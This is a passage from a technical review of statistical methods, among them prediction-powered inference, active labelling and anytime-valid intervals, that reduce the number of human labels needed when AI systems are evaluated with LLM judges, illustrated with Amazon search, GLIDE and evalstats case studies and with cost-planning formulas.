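GPT-4o probably contributes little to the gain of 4.19. For the regression coefficients, the selection rule also uses each text's influence on the coefficient, which anyone can calculate before labelling. If few requests contain "we" or "our", most labels in a random sample go to texts that provide little information about the effect of those words, so a rule that favours informative texts would help even without a judge. The results with the older GPT-3.5 fit this explanation, since the gain for first-person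 plurals was practically unchanged at 4.21 while the gains for the two averages fell to 1.17 and 1.23.

A robustness test on the headlines comes closest to isolating the value of GPT-4o's confidence scores. Gligorić and colleagues added increasing random noise to the scores until they barely differed between correct and incorrect labels. With 500 human labels, the gain fell only from 1.43 to 1.41, while random labelling with λ = 1 gave 0.97. Knowing where GPT-4o was unsure was therefore worth about 2% more labels. Most of the advantage over random labelling with λ = 1 must have come from something else, and the researchers credit the tuning of λ.

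The exact gains for these tasks are uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. The noise test starts from a gain of 1.43 for the headlines, but the main results give 2.03 for what appears to be the same task with the same number of labels. Another robustness test gives a gain of 3.48 for hedging with 1,100 labels, compared with 1.30 in the main results with 500. The abstract's claim of "over 25%" fewer labels in every setting is slightly too high, since a gain of 1.30 saves 23%.

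The coverage results are more consistent. Intervals from active labelling covered the full-data value in at least 91% of trials on all five quantities. Intervals from GPT-4o's labels alone failed on four, and failed worst on the headlines, where GPT-4o agreed most closely with the human labels (kappa 0.57). GPT-4o's labels showed that affirming words made a headline more likely to treat warming as a serious concern, whereas the human labels showed the opposite.

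### Predicting a new model's answers from older models

Factorized Active Querying, a method from Wu and colleagues, estimates a new model's accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions by asking it only some of them. It uses predictions based on older models' results on the same questions, rather than a judge's scores.

It starts with a factor model, which gives every AI model a short list of numbers for its abilities and every question a matching list for the abilities it requires. To predict the chance of a correct answer, the factor model multiplies the matching numbers, adds the products, and converts the total x into a probability with 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Suppose the two abilities are mathematics and reading, and an AI model has 2 for mathematics and −1 for reading. On a question that requires only mathematics (1, 0), the total is 2 and the predicted chance of success is 88%. On a question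 that requires only reading (0, 1), the total is −1 and the chance is 27%. In practice, each list has 8 to 64 numbers, which the computer finds from past results and which need not correspond to abilities a person could name.

The method initially assumes that a new model has the average abilities of the older ones. After each answer, it updates the model's abilities but leaves the numbers for the questions unchanged. It favours questions that reveal most about those abilities early on, and later those where the predicted chance of success, p, is close to one half. The later selection probabilities are roughly proportional to √(p(1 − p)), so a question with even odds is about five times as likely to be chosen as one the model is predicted to get right 99% of the time. The final estimate is again an average prediction plus a correction weighted by inverse selection probabilities, so it is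 unbiased even if the factor model is wrong.

Wu and colleagues tested this on about 4,400 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of benchmark results. The older half provided the past results, and the newer half served as the new models. The two question sets were MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions, and a combination of five other benchmarks with 9,574 questions in total.

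| Past results available | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| All results for 2,200 older models | Uniform sampling | 4 to 5 |
| All results for 2,200 older models | Strongest alternative method | 1.8 to 2.4 |
| None on this benchmark (GPQA), only on MMLU-Pro | Uniform sampling | Up to 1.32 |

The largest gain was 5.01, with 1,500 questions from MMLU-Pro. With the full history of past results, gains stayed between 4 and 5 for most budgets from 2.5% to 25% of the questions, so the maximum is not an outlier. Coverage was within one percentage point of the 95% target. With only 12% to 42% of the past results, the method still clearly beat the alternatives, but with 0.1% its advantage was small and disappeared at the two largest budgets.

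The comparison with the strongest alternative is more informative. The alternatives could use each question's average difficulty, which is a much simpler summary of the same history. Wu and colleagues also chose the best alternative after seeing the results, which favours the alternatives. The larger multiple may also come partly from a weak baseline. In the paper's formula, uniform sampling divides the number of correct answers by the planned number of questions, although the actual number varies by chance. For a model with 40% accuracy, this estimate has 1.67 times the variance of an ordinary average. If the researchers used that formula in their calculations, a fivefold gain for such a model would be a threefold gain over the ordinary average.

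The choice of questions also accounts for less of the gain than the method's name suggests. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues kept the factor model but replaced their selection rule with an older one that goes through the questions in a fixed order and decides whether to ask each one. Their own rule gave narrower intervals when the budget was below about 10% of the questions. With larger budgets the older rule did better, and it did best when its selection probabilities were nearly uniform, so most of the gain at those budgets came from the predictions. Their method also loses some efficiency at larger budgets because it can draw the same question more than once. When the researchers excluded questions they had already asked, the intervals no longer had the right coverage.

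### Could the same method save human labels?

These experiments checked every answer against a key or a fixed rule, without human readers, so the method saved only the cost of running the new model. Wu and colleagues suggest that it could also help where doctors or lawyers check the answers, but they did not test it on human verdicts.

Reusing other models' results could work if each new system answers the same fixed set of questions and people have already judged many earlier systems on them. Chatbot Arena doesn't meet this condition because visitors write their own prompts. Samples from a company's logs don't meet it either. AttributedQA has the right structure because 19 systems answered the same 1,000 questions.

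The difficulty is how much history the method needs. In the experiment with 12% of past results, each question had about 265 earlier outcomes. For a benchmark the size of MMLU-Pro, that would be more than three million human verdicts. In the experiment with 0.1%, each question had only about two. The nineteenth AttributedQA system would have 18 per question, much closer to the second case. A team that already owns those verdicts can use them for free, but it should not expect a gain near five from so few, and rater noise would lower the gain further. The method also does not yet handle graded scores, only pass or fail.

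### Labelling until the estimate is precise enough

So far, the team has chosen its number of labels in advance. It may prefer to check the interval after each batch and stop once it is narrow enough. An ordinary 95% interval isn't reliable for this, because its guarantee covers a single look at a sample size fixed beforehand, and each extra look adds another chance of missing the true value. An anytime-valid interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every look, so the team can stop whenever it likes.

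One way to build such an interval is with imaginary bets. For every candidate value of the average, such as 60%, a gambler starts with one dollar and bets that this value is wrong. If 60% is correct, the bets are fair at best, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The interval keeps every candidate whose gambler has not yet reached 20 dollars.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, applied this idea to benchmark questions, using predictions from the factor model of Wu and colleagues. They simulated 500 questions under five conditions, some with a new model much like the older ones and others with a very different one, and counted how many questions each of four selection rules needed before the interval was narrow enough. No rule was best in every condition. Uniform sampling was competitive in all five when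 combined with the betting method, while some of the more elaborate rules did worse.

Very uneven probabilities work badly here because the gambler must never be able to go into debt. A rarely chosen question carries a large weight when it does come up, so the gambler has to keep every stake small. With 500 questions and a candidate value of 50%, the largest allowed stake on the true value being above 50% is 0.67 under uniform sampling. If the least likely question has only a twentieth of its uniform probability, the limit falls to 0.05, and evidence builds up much more slowly. In one experiment, Hsu and Shekhar gave the selection rule the true probability of success on every question, but with the betting method it still did much worse than uniform sampling. A second method, based on likelihood ratios, was less sensitive to uneven probabilities but suffered more from inaccurate predictions.

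These results do not contradict the gains on the leaderboard data, because Hsu and Shekhar simulated their outcomes and required a stronger guarantee from the intervals. They also describe their paper as preliminary. Still, the results suggest that a team that wants to stop early should start with uniform sampling and adopt a more complicated rule only if it does better on the team's own data.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem with human labels. Items arrive one at a time, three language models judge each one, and the method sends it to a person with a calculated probability. The method selects items at a constant rate until it has at least 30 human labels. It then uses the earlier labels to estimate which kinds of items have the least predictable human verdicts, and selects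 those more often. Every item keeps a minimum chance of selection.

Learning the allocation from a pilot made the intervals unreliable on AttributedQA. The betting method avoids that problem because it sets each item's probability of being labeled before anyone sees the label, weights the label by exactly that probability, and has a guarantee that does not depend on an estimated variance.

On Chatbot Arena votes, Gao and colleagues needed about 870 human labels on average to reach an interval 0.10 wide, compared with about 1,100 for the strongest competing method. That is a saving of 21%, or a gain of 1.26. Both methods use the judges' scores, so the figure does not measure the saving over human labels alone.

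It does give an idea of how many extra labels the freedom to stop early requires. An ordinary 95% interval of the same width, with the sample size fixed in advance and no judge, needs at most 384 votes, and even a 99% interval needs only about 660. The theory in the same paper suggests an increase of about this size. An ordinary 95% interval excludes a candidate value when a standard test statistic exceeds 3.84. For the betting method, the threshold is roughly 6 plus the natural logarithm of the number of items seen, leaving out constant terms. After 1,000 items that is about 13, and the number of labels needed for a given width rises roughly in proportion to the threshold. A team that knows the precision it needs and can commit to a sample size would therefore save far more labels by using an ordinary interval than by choosing a better anytime-valid method.

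## Reports from production: search ranking and the review of AI conversations

Researchers measured most of the gains so far by hiding labels they already had and checking how well they could estimate the average without them. A company that uses the same estimator to decide what to launch has no hidden labels to check against, so it can't easily tell how many it saved. Two industrial projects from 2026, one at Amazon and one at the Paris firm Emerton Data, report gains of about 1.2 to 1.6 on real public datasets, but neither measured a saving on a company's own traffic.

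### Fitting search results to the estimator

Amazon runs a shopping app in India for resellers who buy on behalf of other people. Many of its users search in "Hinglish" (Hindi words in Latin letters), which the search engine handles badly. The app's engineers wanted a language model to rewrite the queries first, but they had no dedicated annotators to check whether this improved the results. In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) describe how they estimated the improvement with a small number of human labels and an automatic judge.

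The researchers wanted to estimate Precision@4, the share of the first four results that are relevant, averaged over queries. People and judges label single products, but the estimator uses one human score (Y) and one judge score (J) per query. If a person finds three of the four products relevant, Y is 0.75. The judge gives a verdict on each product with one of six confidence phrases, from "About Even" to "Almost Certain", which the researchers convert into a probability of relevance. Suppose the four probabilities for the same query are 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7. The researchers multiply probabilities to find the chance of each of the 16 possible patterns of relevant and irrelevant results. They then average Precision@4 over the patterns, weighted by those chances, which gives a J of 0.70. With Y and J for each query, they apply tuned PPI as usual.

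Divekar and Majumder say this greatly reduces computation, because a naive version would go through every pattern of relevance across a catalogue of millions of products. For Precision@4 the calculation can be even simpler, because the result always equals the average of the four probabilities. The method assumes that the judge's four probabilities are independent, and *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) lists this as a limitation. The assumption doesn't affect an average, but it would matter for other measures, such as the chance that at least one result is relevant.

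### The gain on public search data

The researchers measured the gain on ESCI, a public collection of Amazon searches with human relevance labels. With 30 labelled queries and no judge, the standard error of Precision@4 was 4.45 percentage points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements on 60,000 further queries reduced it to 3.50. The gain is the square of the ratio, (4.45/3.50)² = 1.62, so 30 labelled queries with the judge gave the same standard error as about 48 without it. Divekar's "21% relative reduction" in standard error therefore means 38% fewer labels for the same standard error. A correlation of about 0.62 would produce this saving.

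Divekar calls these "30 human annotations", but each one is a query with four labelled products, so the work required 120 relevance labels. The gain is the same in either unit.

With the smaller Claude 3 Haiku as the judge, the standard error was 3.86, a gain of 1.33. Jina Turbo, a model built to rank search results, had a standard error of 4.26, a gain of only 1.09.

These numbers are less certain than they look, because another table in the same paper gives different ones for the same set-up.

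| Queries scored only by the judge | Standard error, Sonnet | Gain | Standard error, Haiku | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.45 | 1.66 | 4.02 | 1.23 |
| 3,000 | 3.67 | 1.47 | 4.10 | 1.18 |
| 60,000, first table | 4.45 | 1.00 | 4.80 | 0.86 |
| 60,000, second table | 3.50 | 1.62 | 3.86 | 1.33 |

In the first table, the gain from using the judge disappears as the judge scores more queries. The extra scores can't be the cause, because for any fixed λ they can only reduce the variance. The second table is more plausible, and Divekar repeats its figures in the later paper. But chance greatly affects the figures in both tables. The researchers describe drawing 50 samples of labelled queries, and a standard error calculated from 50 draws is uncertain by about 10%. Even if both methods used the same 50 samples, the true gain could be from about 1.1 to 2.3.

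The choice of data probably favoured the judge. ESCI has four relevance categories: exact match, substitute, complement and irrelevant. Divekar and Majumder dropped substitutes and complements, the two ambiguous categories. It should be much easier to tell a matching phone from a frying pan than to decide whether a similar phone is an acceptable substitute. Partial matches were common in the app's own results, and counting them as relevant raised the human estimate of Precision@4 for the existing search engine by about 32 points.

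### Three variants and a sales test

For the launch decision, the team compared the existing search engine (the control) with two ways of rewriting queries. T1 translated Hinglish and corrected errors, and T2 also preserved Indian terms such as "kurti" that appear in the product catalogue. Domain experts labelled the results for 100 queries in two hours, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged another 8,400. If the three variants returned different products, the experts had up to 1,200 products to label.

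The table shows the estimates of Precision@4. The published percentages include an undisclosed shift to protect business data, so only the differences between variants are meaningful.

| Estimate | Control | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only, partial matches irrelevant | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Combined, partial matches irrelevant | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |
| Human labels only, partial matches relevant | 93.0% | 97.6% | 97.3% |
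| Combined, partial matches relevant | 89.5% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| Judge only | 74.9% | 77.4% | 77.6% |

Amazon then tried the variants on live shoppers. Compared with the control, daily sales rose by 4.07% with T1 and 1.74% with T2, and the company launched T1. Divekar and Majumder treat this as confirmation of their method, because the combined estimate had ranked T1 first, T2 second and the control last when partial matches were counted as irrelevant.

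The sales result supports that ranking, although sales also depend on things other than relevance. It can't show how many labels the judge saved. To calculate that, the team would need to know how large the error was with and without the judge. A single launch gives only one ranking of three variants, and a random guess would pick the best variant a third of the time.

In this case the human labels alone were enough to find the winner. The researchers also estimated precision for the first result and the first two results, bringing the total to six comparisons across the two definitions of relevance. The human labels put T1 first in all six. The combined estimate put T1 first in three and T2 first in the other three, mostly by tiny margins. This split may explain why two of the paper's lessons contradict each other. One is that the offline estimates correctly predicted T1 would win, and the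 next is that T2 "initially appeared superior in offline analysis".

The differences between T1 and T2 were probably too small to measure reliably with 100 queries. If queries varied as much as they did on ESCI, each human-only estimate would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, though using the same queries for every variant would make the comparison somewhat more precise. When the paper claims two hours of labelling "versus weeks for traditional approaches", it is comparing the method with a much larger human audit, which would also have been more precise.

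An outside reader can repeat the ESCI experiment, since the data is public and the paper prints a judge prompt, but cannot check the production estimates or the sales figures. Divekar and Majumder both worked at Amazon and published the paper in a conference track for deployed applications, where a failed launch would have been unlikely to appear. Neither paper reports how often two annotators agreed about the same product. Label quality could have been a problem, because one person labelling 1,200 products in two hours would have had six seconds for each.

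### GLIDE's effective sample sizes

Martinon and colleagues at Emerton Data released their estimators as an open-source library called GLIDE. They intend it for reviewing model outputs, conversations and the actions of AI agents. The library reports an effective sample size with each estimate.

Most of the published examples use simulated data. Three of these are GLIDE tutorials (*Standard annotation budget*, *Quickstart* and *Uncertainty scores available*). The fourth is the paper's simulation with a correlation of 0.9, described earlier and included in the table for comparison. Two GLIDE *Case Study* examples use real data from public benchmarks, R-Judge for agent safety and Spider for database queries.

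| Data | Judge | Estimator | Correlation | Labels | Effective labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated conversations | Simulated | Tuned PPI | 0.65 | 200 | 328 | 1.64 |
| Simulated, quickstart | Simulated | Tuned PPI | 0.70 | 100 | 152 | 1.52 |
| Simulated conversations | Simulated | Active labelling | 0.55 | 183 | 208 | 1.14 |
| Simulated, paper | Simulated | Tuned PPI with bootstrap intervals | 0.90 | 500 | 1,100 | 2.2 |
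| R-Judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Tuned PPI | 0.59 | 100 | 143 | 1.43 |
| R-Judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Active labelling | 0.59 | 100 | 148 | 1.48 |
| R-Judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Stratified by application | 0.59 | 100 | 157 | 1.57 |
| Spider | Unnamed language model | Stratified by database | Not given | 350 | 412 | 1.18 |

The paper's appendix also shows a sample output in which 200 labels have an effective size of 354, a 1.77-fold gain, but gives no dataset or correlation for it.

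The developers chose the correlation in these simulations, so the gains are not evidence about real judges. In the first row, 10% of conversations contain a fabricated claim and the judge flags 5%. At those rates, a correlation of 0.65 is close to the highest possible. To reach it, 95% of the judge's flags must be right, which means it wrongly flags only about one in 360 of the conversations without a fabricated claim. Each tutorial also shows a single random draw, which explains why the quickstart's gain is 1.52 when the formula predicts 1.79.

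The first tutorial concludes that "200 human annotations is all you need". Its combined 95% interval for the rate of fabrication runs from 5.4% to 11.1%, so whether 200 is enough depends on the decision. The tutorial also treats each conversation as one item. If reviewers label every turn instead, the labels are not independent, because an assistant that invents a fact in one turn may well repeat it in the next. GLIDE's *Clustered data* tutorial has about 330 labelled turns from only 40 conversations. If the correlation between turns in the same conversation were 0.2, those labels would give about as much information as 135 independent ones, before any gain from using a judge. Amazon's method avoids this problem by counting queries instead of products.

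### Real records of AI agents

R-Judge is the most useful of these cases for anyone who reviews AI agents. It contains 568 records of agents working for users in areas such as finance, programming and web browsing, each labelled by whether the agent behaved unsafely. Martinon and colleagues call the labels expert annotations, but according to *R-Judge* (2024), trained annotators made and cross-checked them, which isn't quite the same as review by security specialists.

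The developers hid all but 100 labels, estimated the share of unsafe records, and repeated this 1,000 times. People had labelled 52.5% of the records unsafe, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 65.5%. The published averages and correlation imply that Claude caught 92% of the unsafe records but also flagged 36% of the safe ones. With a correlation of 0.59 and a pool of this size, the formula predicts a gain of 1.40, close to the measured 1.43. The gain rose to 1.57 when the developers grouped the records by application and labelled more where Claude's verdicts varied most, so most of the benefit came from the ordinary correction.

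The code also drops records on which the judge gave no usable verdict. It apparently dropped two, since the averages match a total of 566. Losing two records makes no difference here, but a judge in production might refuse to assess the most dangerous conversations, and leaving those out would bias the estimate.

The "ground truth" labels in the Spider result came from a program, not from people. The task was to turn questions into database queries, and the program compared each query with a reference answer. The gain of 1.18 comes from one draw of 350 labels. It suggests a correlation of only about 0.46, if we ignore the effect of grouping by database.

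GLIDE's results are much easier to check than Amazon's. The developers published the code and both datasets, including the judge's verdicts, so a reader can recalculate the gains without paying for judge calls. Emerton Data funded the paper and has an interest in the library looking useful, and the developers chose which benchmarks to show. Still, the gains they published on real data are modest, and smaller than two of the four gains in their simulations.

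Neither case study measured the quality of the labels it treated as correct. Martinon and colleagues leave disagreement between human experts to future versions of the library. R-Judge's annotators cross-checked their labels to remove ambiguity. A company whose reviewers each label different conversations, with nobody checking the labels, should therefore expect noisier labels and probably a smaller gain from the same judge.

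## Small samples, judge costs and planning a label budget

A team has to decide how many labels to collect before it knows how well its judge correlates with its raters. Many teams can afford only a few dozen labels per system, far fewer than the hundreds used in most of the experiments so far. With so few labels, λ and the expected saving are hard to estimate, and the cost of running the judge can offset much of the saving.

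*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, by Ian Arawjo of the Université de Montréal, reports the most detailed tests at this scale. It introduces evalstats, an open-source Python package that compares AI systems and uses PPI to correct for the judge's errors.

### Effective labels in the evalstats simulations

Each simulated pool held 1,000 judge-scored items, 15 to 200 of which also had human labels. Arawjo varied the judge's quality, the size of the true difference between two systems, and the pattern of the judge's errors. Some judges made moderate errors on all items, while others were nearly right on 90% of items and badly wrong on the rest. Arawjo ran each combination 500 times, recorded how often the corrected test detected the difference, and calculated how many human labels an ordinary test would need to detect it as often.

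The table compares the results with the gain formula. The third column averages the formula over the eight label counts in the simulation.

| ρ² | Average measured gain | Formula, pool of 1,000 | Formula, very large pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Under 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 1.57 | 1.59 | 1.67 |
| 0.6 | About 2.3 | 2.27 | 2.50 |

The measured gains are very close to the formula's predictions once it accounts for pool size. The lowest gains were 1.36 at a ρ² of 0.4 and 1.06 at a ρ² of 0.2. Based on these results, Arawjo recommends a judge with a ρ² of at least 0.4, which gives the equivalent of about 1.5 times as many labels, and advises against one below 0.2.

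Researchers more often report Cohen's kappa (κ) than ρ². If a is the agreement rate, and e is the rate at which judge and raters would agree by chance given how often each passes an answer, then

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

The lenient judge from the question-answering example agrees with raters on 83.8% of answers. Raters pass 70% of answers and the judge passes 77.8%, so they would agree on 61.1% of answers by chance, which gives a κ of 0.58. On a common scale, κ values of 0.61 and above count as "substantial agreement". Arawjo found that a ρ² of 0.4 corresponds to a κ of about 0.6, and a ρ² of 0.2 to about 0.43. Squaring a positive κ from pass-or-fail verdicts gives a cautious estimate of the saving.

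Neither threshold marks a sudden change, since the gain rises smoothly with ρ². A judge's value also depends on the size of the project. With 30 human labels and 300 judge scores, a judge that just meets the recommended threshold adds the equivalent of only 17 labels. GPT-4, whose ρ² of 0.12 on Chatbot Arena is well below the minimum, would still save about 120 votes out of 1,000. The advice to discard such a judge makes sense for a researcher with 30 labels, but not for a company that collects thousands.

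Arawjo also gathered five datasets with both real human labels and judge scores, mainly to check the false positive rates. The correlations between the labels and scores show how often real judges reach the recommended level. The gains in the table assume a very large pool.

| Human labels | Items | Correlation, all judges pooled | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of app-store reviews | 300 | 0.82 | 3.1 |
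| Privacy ratings, each averaged over 50 to 68 people | 250 | 0.73 | 2.1 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 1,293 | 0.24 | 1.06 |
| Grades for machine translations | 1,000 | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Conference decisions to accept or reject a paper | 4,000 | 0.11 | 1.01 |

Only the first two have a ρ² above 0.4. The privacy labels contain little rater noise because each one averages ratings from dozens of people. Most of the correlations combine several judges, some of them small, so the best single judge would probably do better. Still, a recent model does not guarantee a useful saving, since the judges on both the Arena votes and the translations included Claude Haiku 4.5.

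### False positives with and without correction

Researchers who compare two systems usually accept a 5% chance of a false positive, where the test reports a difference between equally good systems. Arawjo measured the false positive rate of nine common statistical tests. Each range in the table runs from the best test to the worst.

| Judge and labelled sample | Uncorrected judge scores | Corrected, average | Corrected, worst scenario |
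|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated judges, random labels | 15–17% | 4.4–5.3% | 10–12.5% |
| Simulated judges, non-random labels | 15–17% | 4.7–6.3% | 18–59% |
| Real judges, random labels | 57–97% | 4.3–5.9% | 8–12.5% |

With random labels, the corrected tests stayed close to 5% on average. The worst scenarios had much higher rates, but each rate comes from only 200 repetitions, so chance alone would push a few of the roughly 2,000 simulated scenarios for each test to 10% or more.

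Non-random labelling caused the serious failures, in simulations of a person who labels suspicious or borderline items instead of a random sample. The Friedman test, which ranks three or more systems on each item, had the highest error rate, at 59%. The paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test, which both compare two systems item by item, were more robust on average, but their error rates still reached 22% and 18% respectively.

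The uncorrected rates for real judges overstate the risk in a typical study. Arawjo deliberately gave each group of items a different judge, so any difference in strictness between the judges appeared as a difference between the groups. Most studies use the same judge for every system, so a bias that affects all systems equally cancels out.

A bias that favours one system does not cancel out when two systems are compared, and a high agreement rate offers little protection against it. In the simulations with scores from 1 to 5, false positives without correction were most common when agreement measures such as weighted κ were between 0.80 and 0.90, and they fell to 5% only above 0.99. This is probably because a judge with low agreement gives noisy scores, which hide a small bias towards one system. With less noise, the same bias becomes statistically significant. For pass-or-fail scores, higher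 agreement did reduce the risk, but some judges with a κ of 0.81 still produced false positives about 37% of the time.

Arawjo demonstrated the problem on 860 essays by students learning English. Trained raters had found no significant difference in quality between essays on four topics (p = 0.47). Six language models then scored the same essays, and their average score agreed with human ratings at κ = 0.66 on a sample of 30 essays per topic. The difference between topics was significant in a standard test on the models' scores (p = 0.0002) but not in the corrected test (p = 0.31). When Arawjo redrew this sample 300 times, the corrected test showed a significant difference in 5.0% of the draws.

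Using only the 30 human ratings per topic would have avoided the false finding equally well. Including the judges made those 30 ratings as informative as about 47, a 1.6-fold gain. This fits the formula, given the test's ρ² of 0.42.

### What it costs to estimate λ

The gain formula assumes that the team knows the best λ, which in practice it has to estimate from its own labels. If human and judge scores both follow a bell curve and the pool is very large, standard regression theory gives the exact loss:

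gain = 1/(1 − ρ²) × (n − 3)/(n − 2)

At a ρ² of 0.4, this reduces the gain from 1.67 to 1.54 with 15 labels and to 1.63 with 50. The loss is small for a good judge, but it can outweigh the benefit of a weak one. The corrected estimate is less precise than one from the human labels alone if ρ² is below 1/(n − 2), which means a correlation below 0.28 with 15 labels or 0.14 with 50. The Arena judges in Arawjo's data have a correlation of 0.24, so using them with 15 labels would make the estimate slightly less precise.

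A small sample also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. The team chooses the λ that best fits its labelled items, so the remaining errors are smaller on those items than they would be on others. Under the same assumptions, the usual variance estimate is on average 14% too low with 15 labels and 4% too low with 50.

Pass-or-fail labels can make λ harder to estimate when one verdict is rare. If people accept 95% of a system's answers, a sample of 15 labels has a 46% chance of being all positive. Such a sample has no variation from which to estimate λ.

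Arawjo cites two papers that found similar limits. Eyre and Madras (2025) reported that PPI can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few labels. *No Free Lunch* found the same for tuned PPI and proposed cross-fitting, which splits the labels so that the team never applies λ to the same items used to estimate it. In Arawjo's simulations, cross-fitting kept the false positive rate slightly closer to 5%, but it gave wider intervals and failed badly when the labels were not a random sample.

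Another remedy is regularisation, which pulls an uncertain λ towards a preset value. Arawjo first tried fixed values. Pulling λ towards 1 gave weak judges too much influence, while pulling it towards 0 wasted good ones. The evalstats package therefore lets the labels choose the target. It redraws the labelled items 800 times, with replacement, and calculates λ each time. The target τ is the share of redraws in which λ is at least 0.5. The package then uses

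λ = w × (estimated λ) + (1 − w) × τ, where w = n/(n + 20)

If 30 labels give an estimated λ of 0.4 and 25% of the redraws reach 0.5, then w is 0.6 and the package uses 0.34 (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.25). With 200 labels, w would be 0.91 and the adjustment would hardly matter. The package also widens the interval to allow for the uncertainty in λ.

This kept false positives near 5% in the simulations, though it could reduce the chance of detecting a real difference by a few percentage points when the judge was very good. The rule assumes that people and the judge use the same scale. If people score from 0 to 1 and the judge from 0 to 100, the best λ is about 0.01 even for an excellent judge, and the rule would pull it towards zero. Converting the judge's scores to the human scale first solves this. The package also limits λ to values between 0 and 1, so it gains nothing from a judge whose scores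 are negatively correlated with the human labels.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) let λ take any value in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, a paper mainly about machine translation. For small samples, they propose a permutation test, which compares the observed difference between two systems with the differences produced by randomly swapping the systems' labels. The test does not require the estimate to follow a bell curve, but it assumes that the differences in human and judge scores are symmetric around their averages.

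Common confidence intervals can fail with few labels, even without a judge. Arawjo tested them on pass rates from 2% to 98%. With 15 labels, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate only 69% of the time, and a bootstrap interval, which redraws the data to estimate uncertainty, did no better. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, contained it 96% of the time. Arawjo advises against most bootstrap intervals for samples under 100 and uses a corrected version of the Wilson interval in evalstats.

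Perfect agreement on a small sample can also mislead. If the judge matches all 30 human labels, PPI estimates its error as zero and gives an interval almost as narrow as if people had labelled the whole pool. But a judge that is wrong on 9% of items still has about a 6% chance of matching all 30. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items to the labelled set, one that the judge scores slightly too high and one slightly too low. The package does not yet do this automatically.

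For these reasons, evalstats gives no corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each system.

### How well a pilot predicts the saving

A team can estimate ρ from a pilot, but a small pilot leaves a wide range of possible savings. The table shows the 95% range for the true correlation when the pilot estimate is 0.6. It uses Fisher's approximation, which assumes the scores are roughly bell-shaped.

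| Pilot labels | Range for ρ | Range for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.13–0.85 | 1.02–3.6 |
| 30 | 0.31–0.79 | 1.10–2.7 |
| 50 | 0.39–0.75 | 1.2–2.3 |
| 100 | 0.46–0.71 | 1.3–2.0 |
| 200 | 0.50–0.68 | 1.3–1.9 |

With 50 labels, a team that expects a gain of 1.56 could have a true gain of 1.2 or 2.3. A pilot this small can identify a useless or an excellent judge, but it often cannot show whether a judge meets Arawjo's recommended ρ² of 0.4.

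Picking the best of several judges in a pilot inflates the estimate of that judge's gain. Suppose six judges all have a true correlation of 0.5, and their errors in the pilot are independent. In a pilot with 50 labels, the best-looking judge would typically show a correlation of about 0.63 and a gain of 1.64, although every judge's true gain is 1.33. Judges often make the same mistakes, so the overestimate is usually smaller, but the team should still measure the chosen judge again on new labels.

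The same applies if the team changes the judge's instructions after seeing where the judge disagrees with raters. Arawjo compares this with adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. As with labels used to train a judge, the correction must not reuse the labels that guided those changes.

Earlier evaluations can predict the saving in human labels more steadily than one pilot. Gao, Sicilia and Shi calculate the squared correlation between human and judge score differences for every pair of systems in a past evaluation, then average these values. The average reliably predicts the saving for a new system only if that system resembles the earlier ones.

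Model documentation sometimes gives an R² based on the size of the judge's errors instead of a correlation. Chen and colleagues show that this R² is never higher than the squared correlation, ρ². A judge that marks every answer one point too low has a poor R², but the correction removes this constant error, so the judge still saves as many labels. Planning a label budget with the published R² is therefore cautious.

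### Including the judge's price

The saving ratio counts only human labels. To include the cost of the judge, let k be the price of one judge score divided by the price of one human label. If a label costs a dollar and a judge score costs a cent, k is 0.01. An evaluation with n human labels and M judge scores then costs as much as n + kM human labels.

The variance of the tuned estimator can be written as

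Var(Y) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/M]

Suppose the team wants the precision that n₀ human labels would give without a judge. The square bracket then has to equal 1/n₀, so multiplying the cost by the bracket gives the cost relative to human labels alone:

(n + kM) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/M] = (1 − ρ²) + kρ² + ρ² × n/M + k(1 − ρ²) × M/n

Only the last two terms depend on how the team divides its money. One rises with M/n and the other falls, and their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This happens at

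M/n = √(ρ² / (k(1 − ρ²)))

With that ratio, the relative cost is

(√(1 − ρ²) + √(kρ²))²

For a free judge, this reduces to 1 − ρ², the usual rule. The table shows the saving in total cost at higher judge prices. The last column gives the price at which the saving disappears, (1 − √(1 − ρ²)) / (1 + √(1 − ρ²)).

| ρ² | Free judge | k = 0.001 | k = 0.01 | k = 0.1 | Break-even k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
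| 0.12 | 12% | 10% | 5% | None | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 22% | 16% | None | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 37% | 30% | 5% | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 57% | 50% | 23% | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 77% | 71% | 47% | 0.38 |

A judge with a ρ² of 0.4 saves 40% of the budget if it is free, but only 5% if each score costs a tenth as much as a human label (k = 0.1). The saving from a weaker judge shrinks faster as its price rises. With a ρ² of 0.12, about GPT-4's level on Arena votes, more than half of the saving disappears at k = 0.01.

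The best pool size also depends on the price. At a ρ² of 0.4, the team should buy about 26 judge scores per human label if k is 0.001, about eight if k is 0.01 and fewer than three if k is 0.1.

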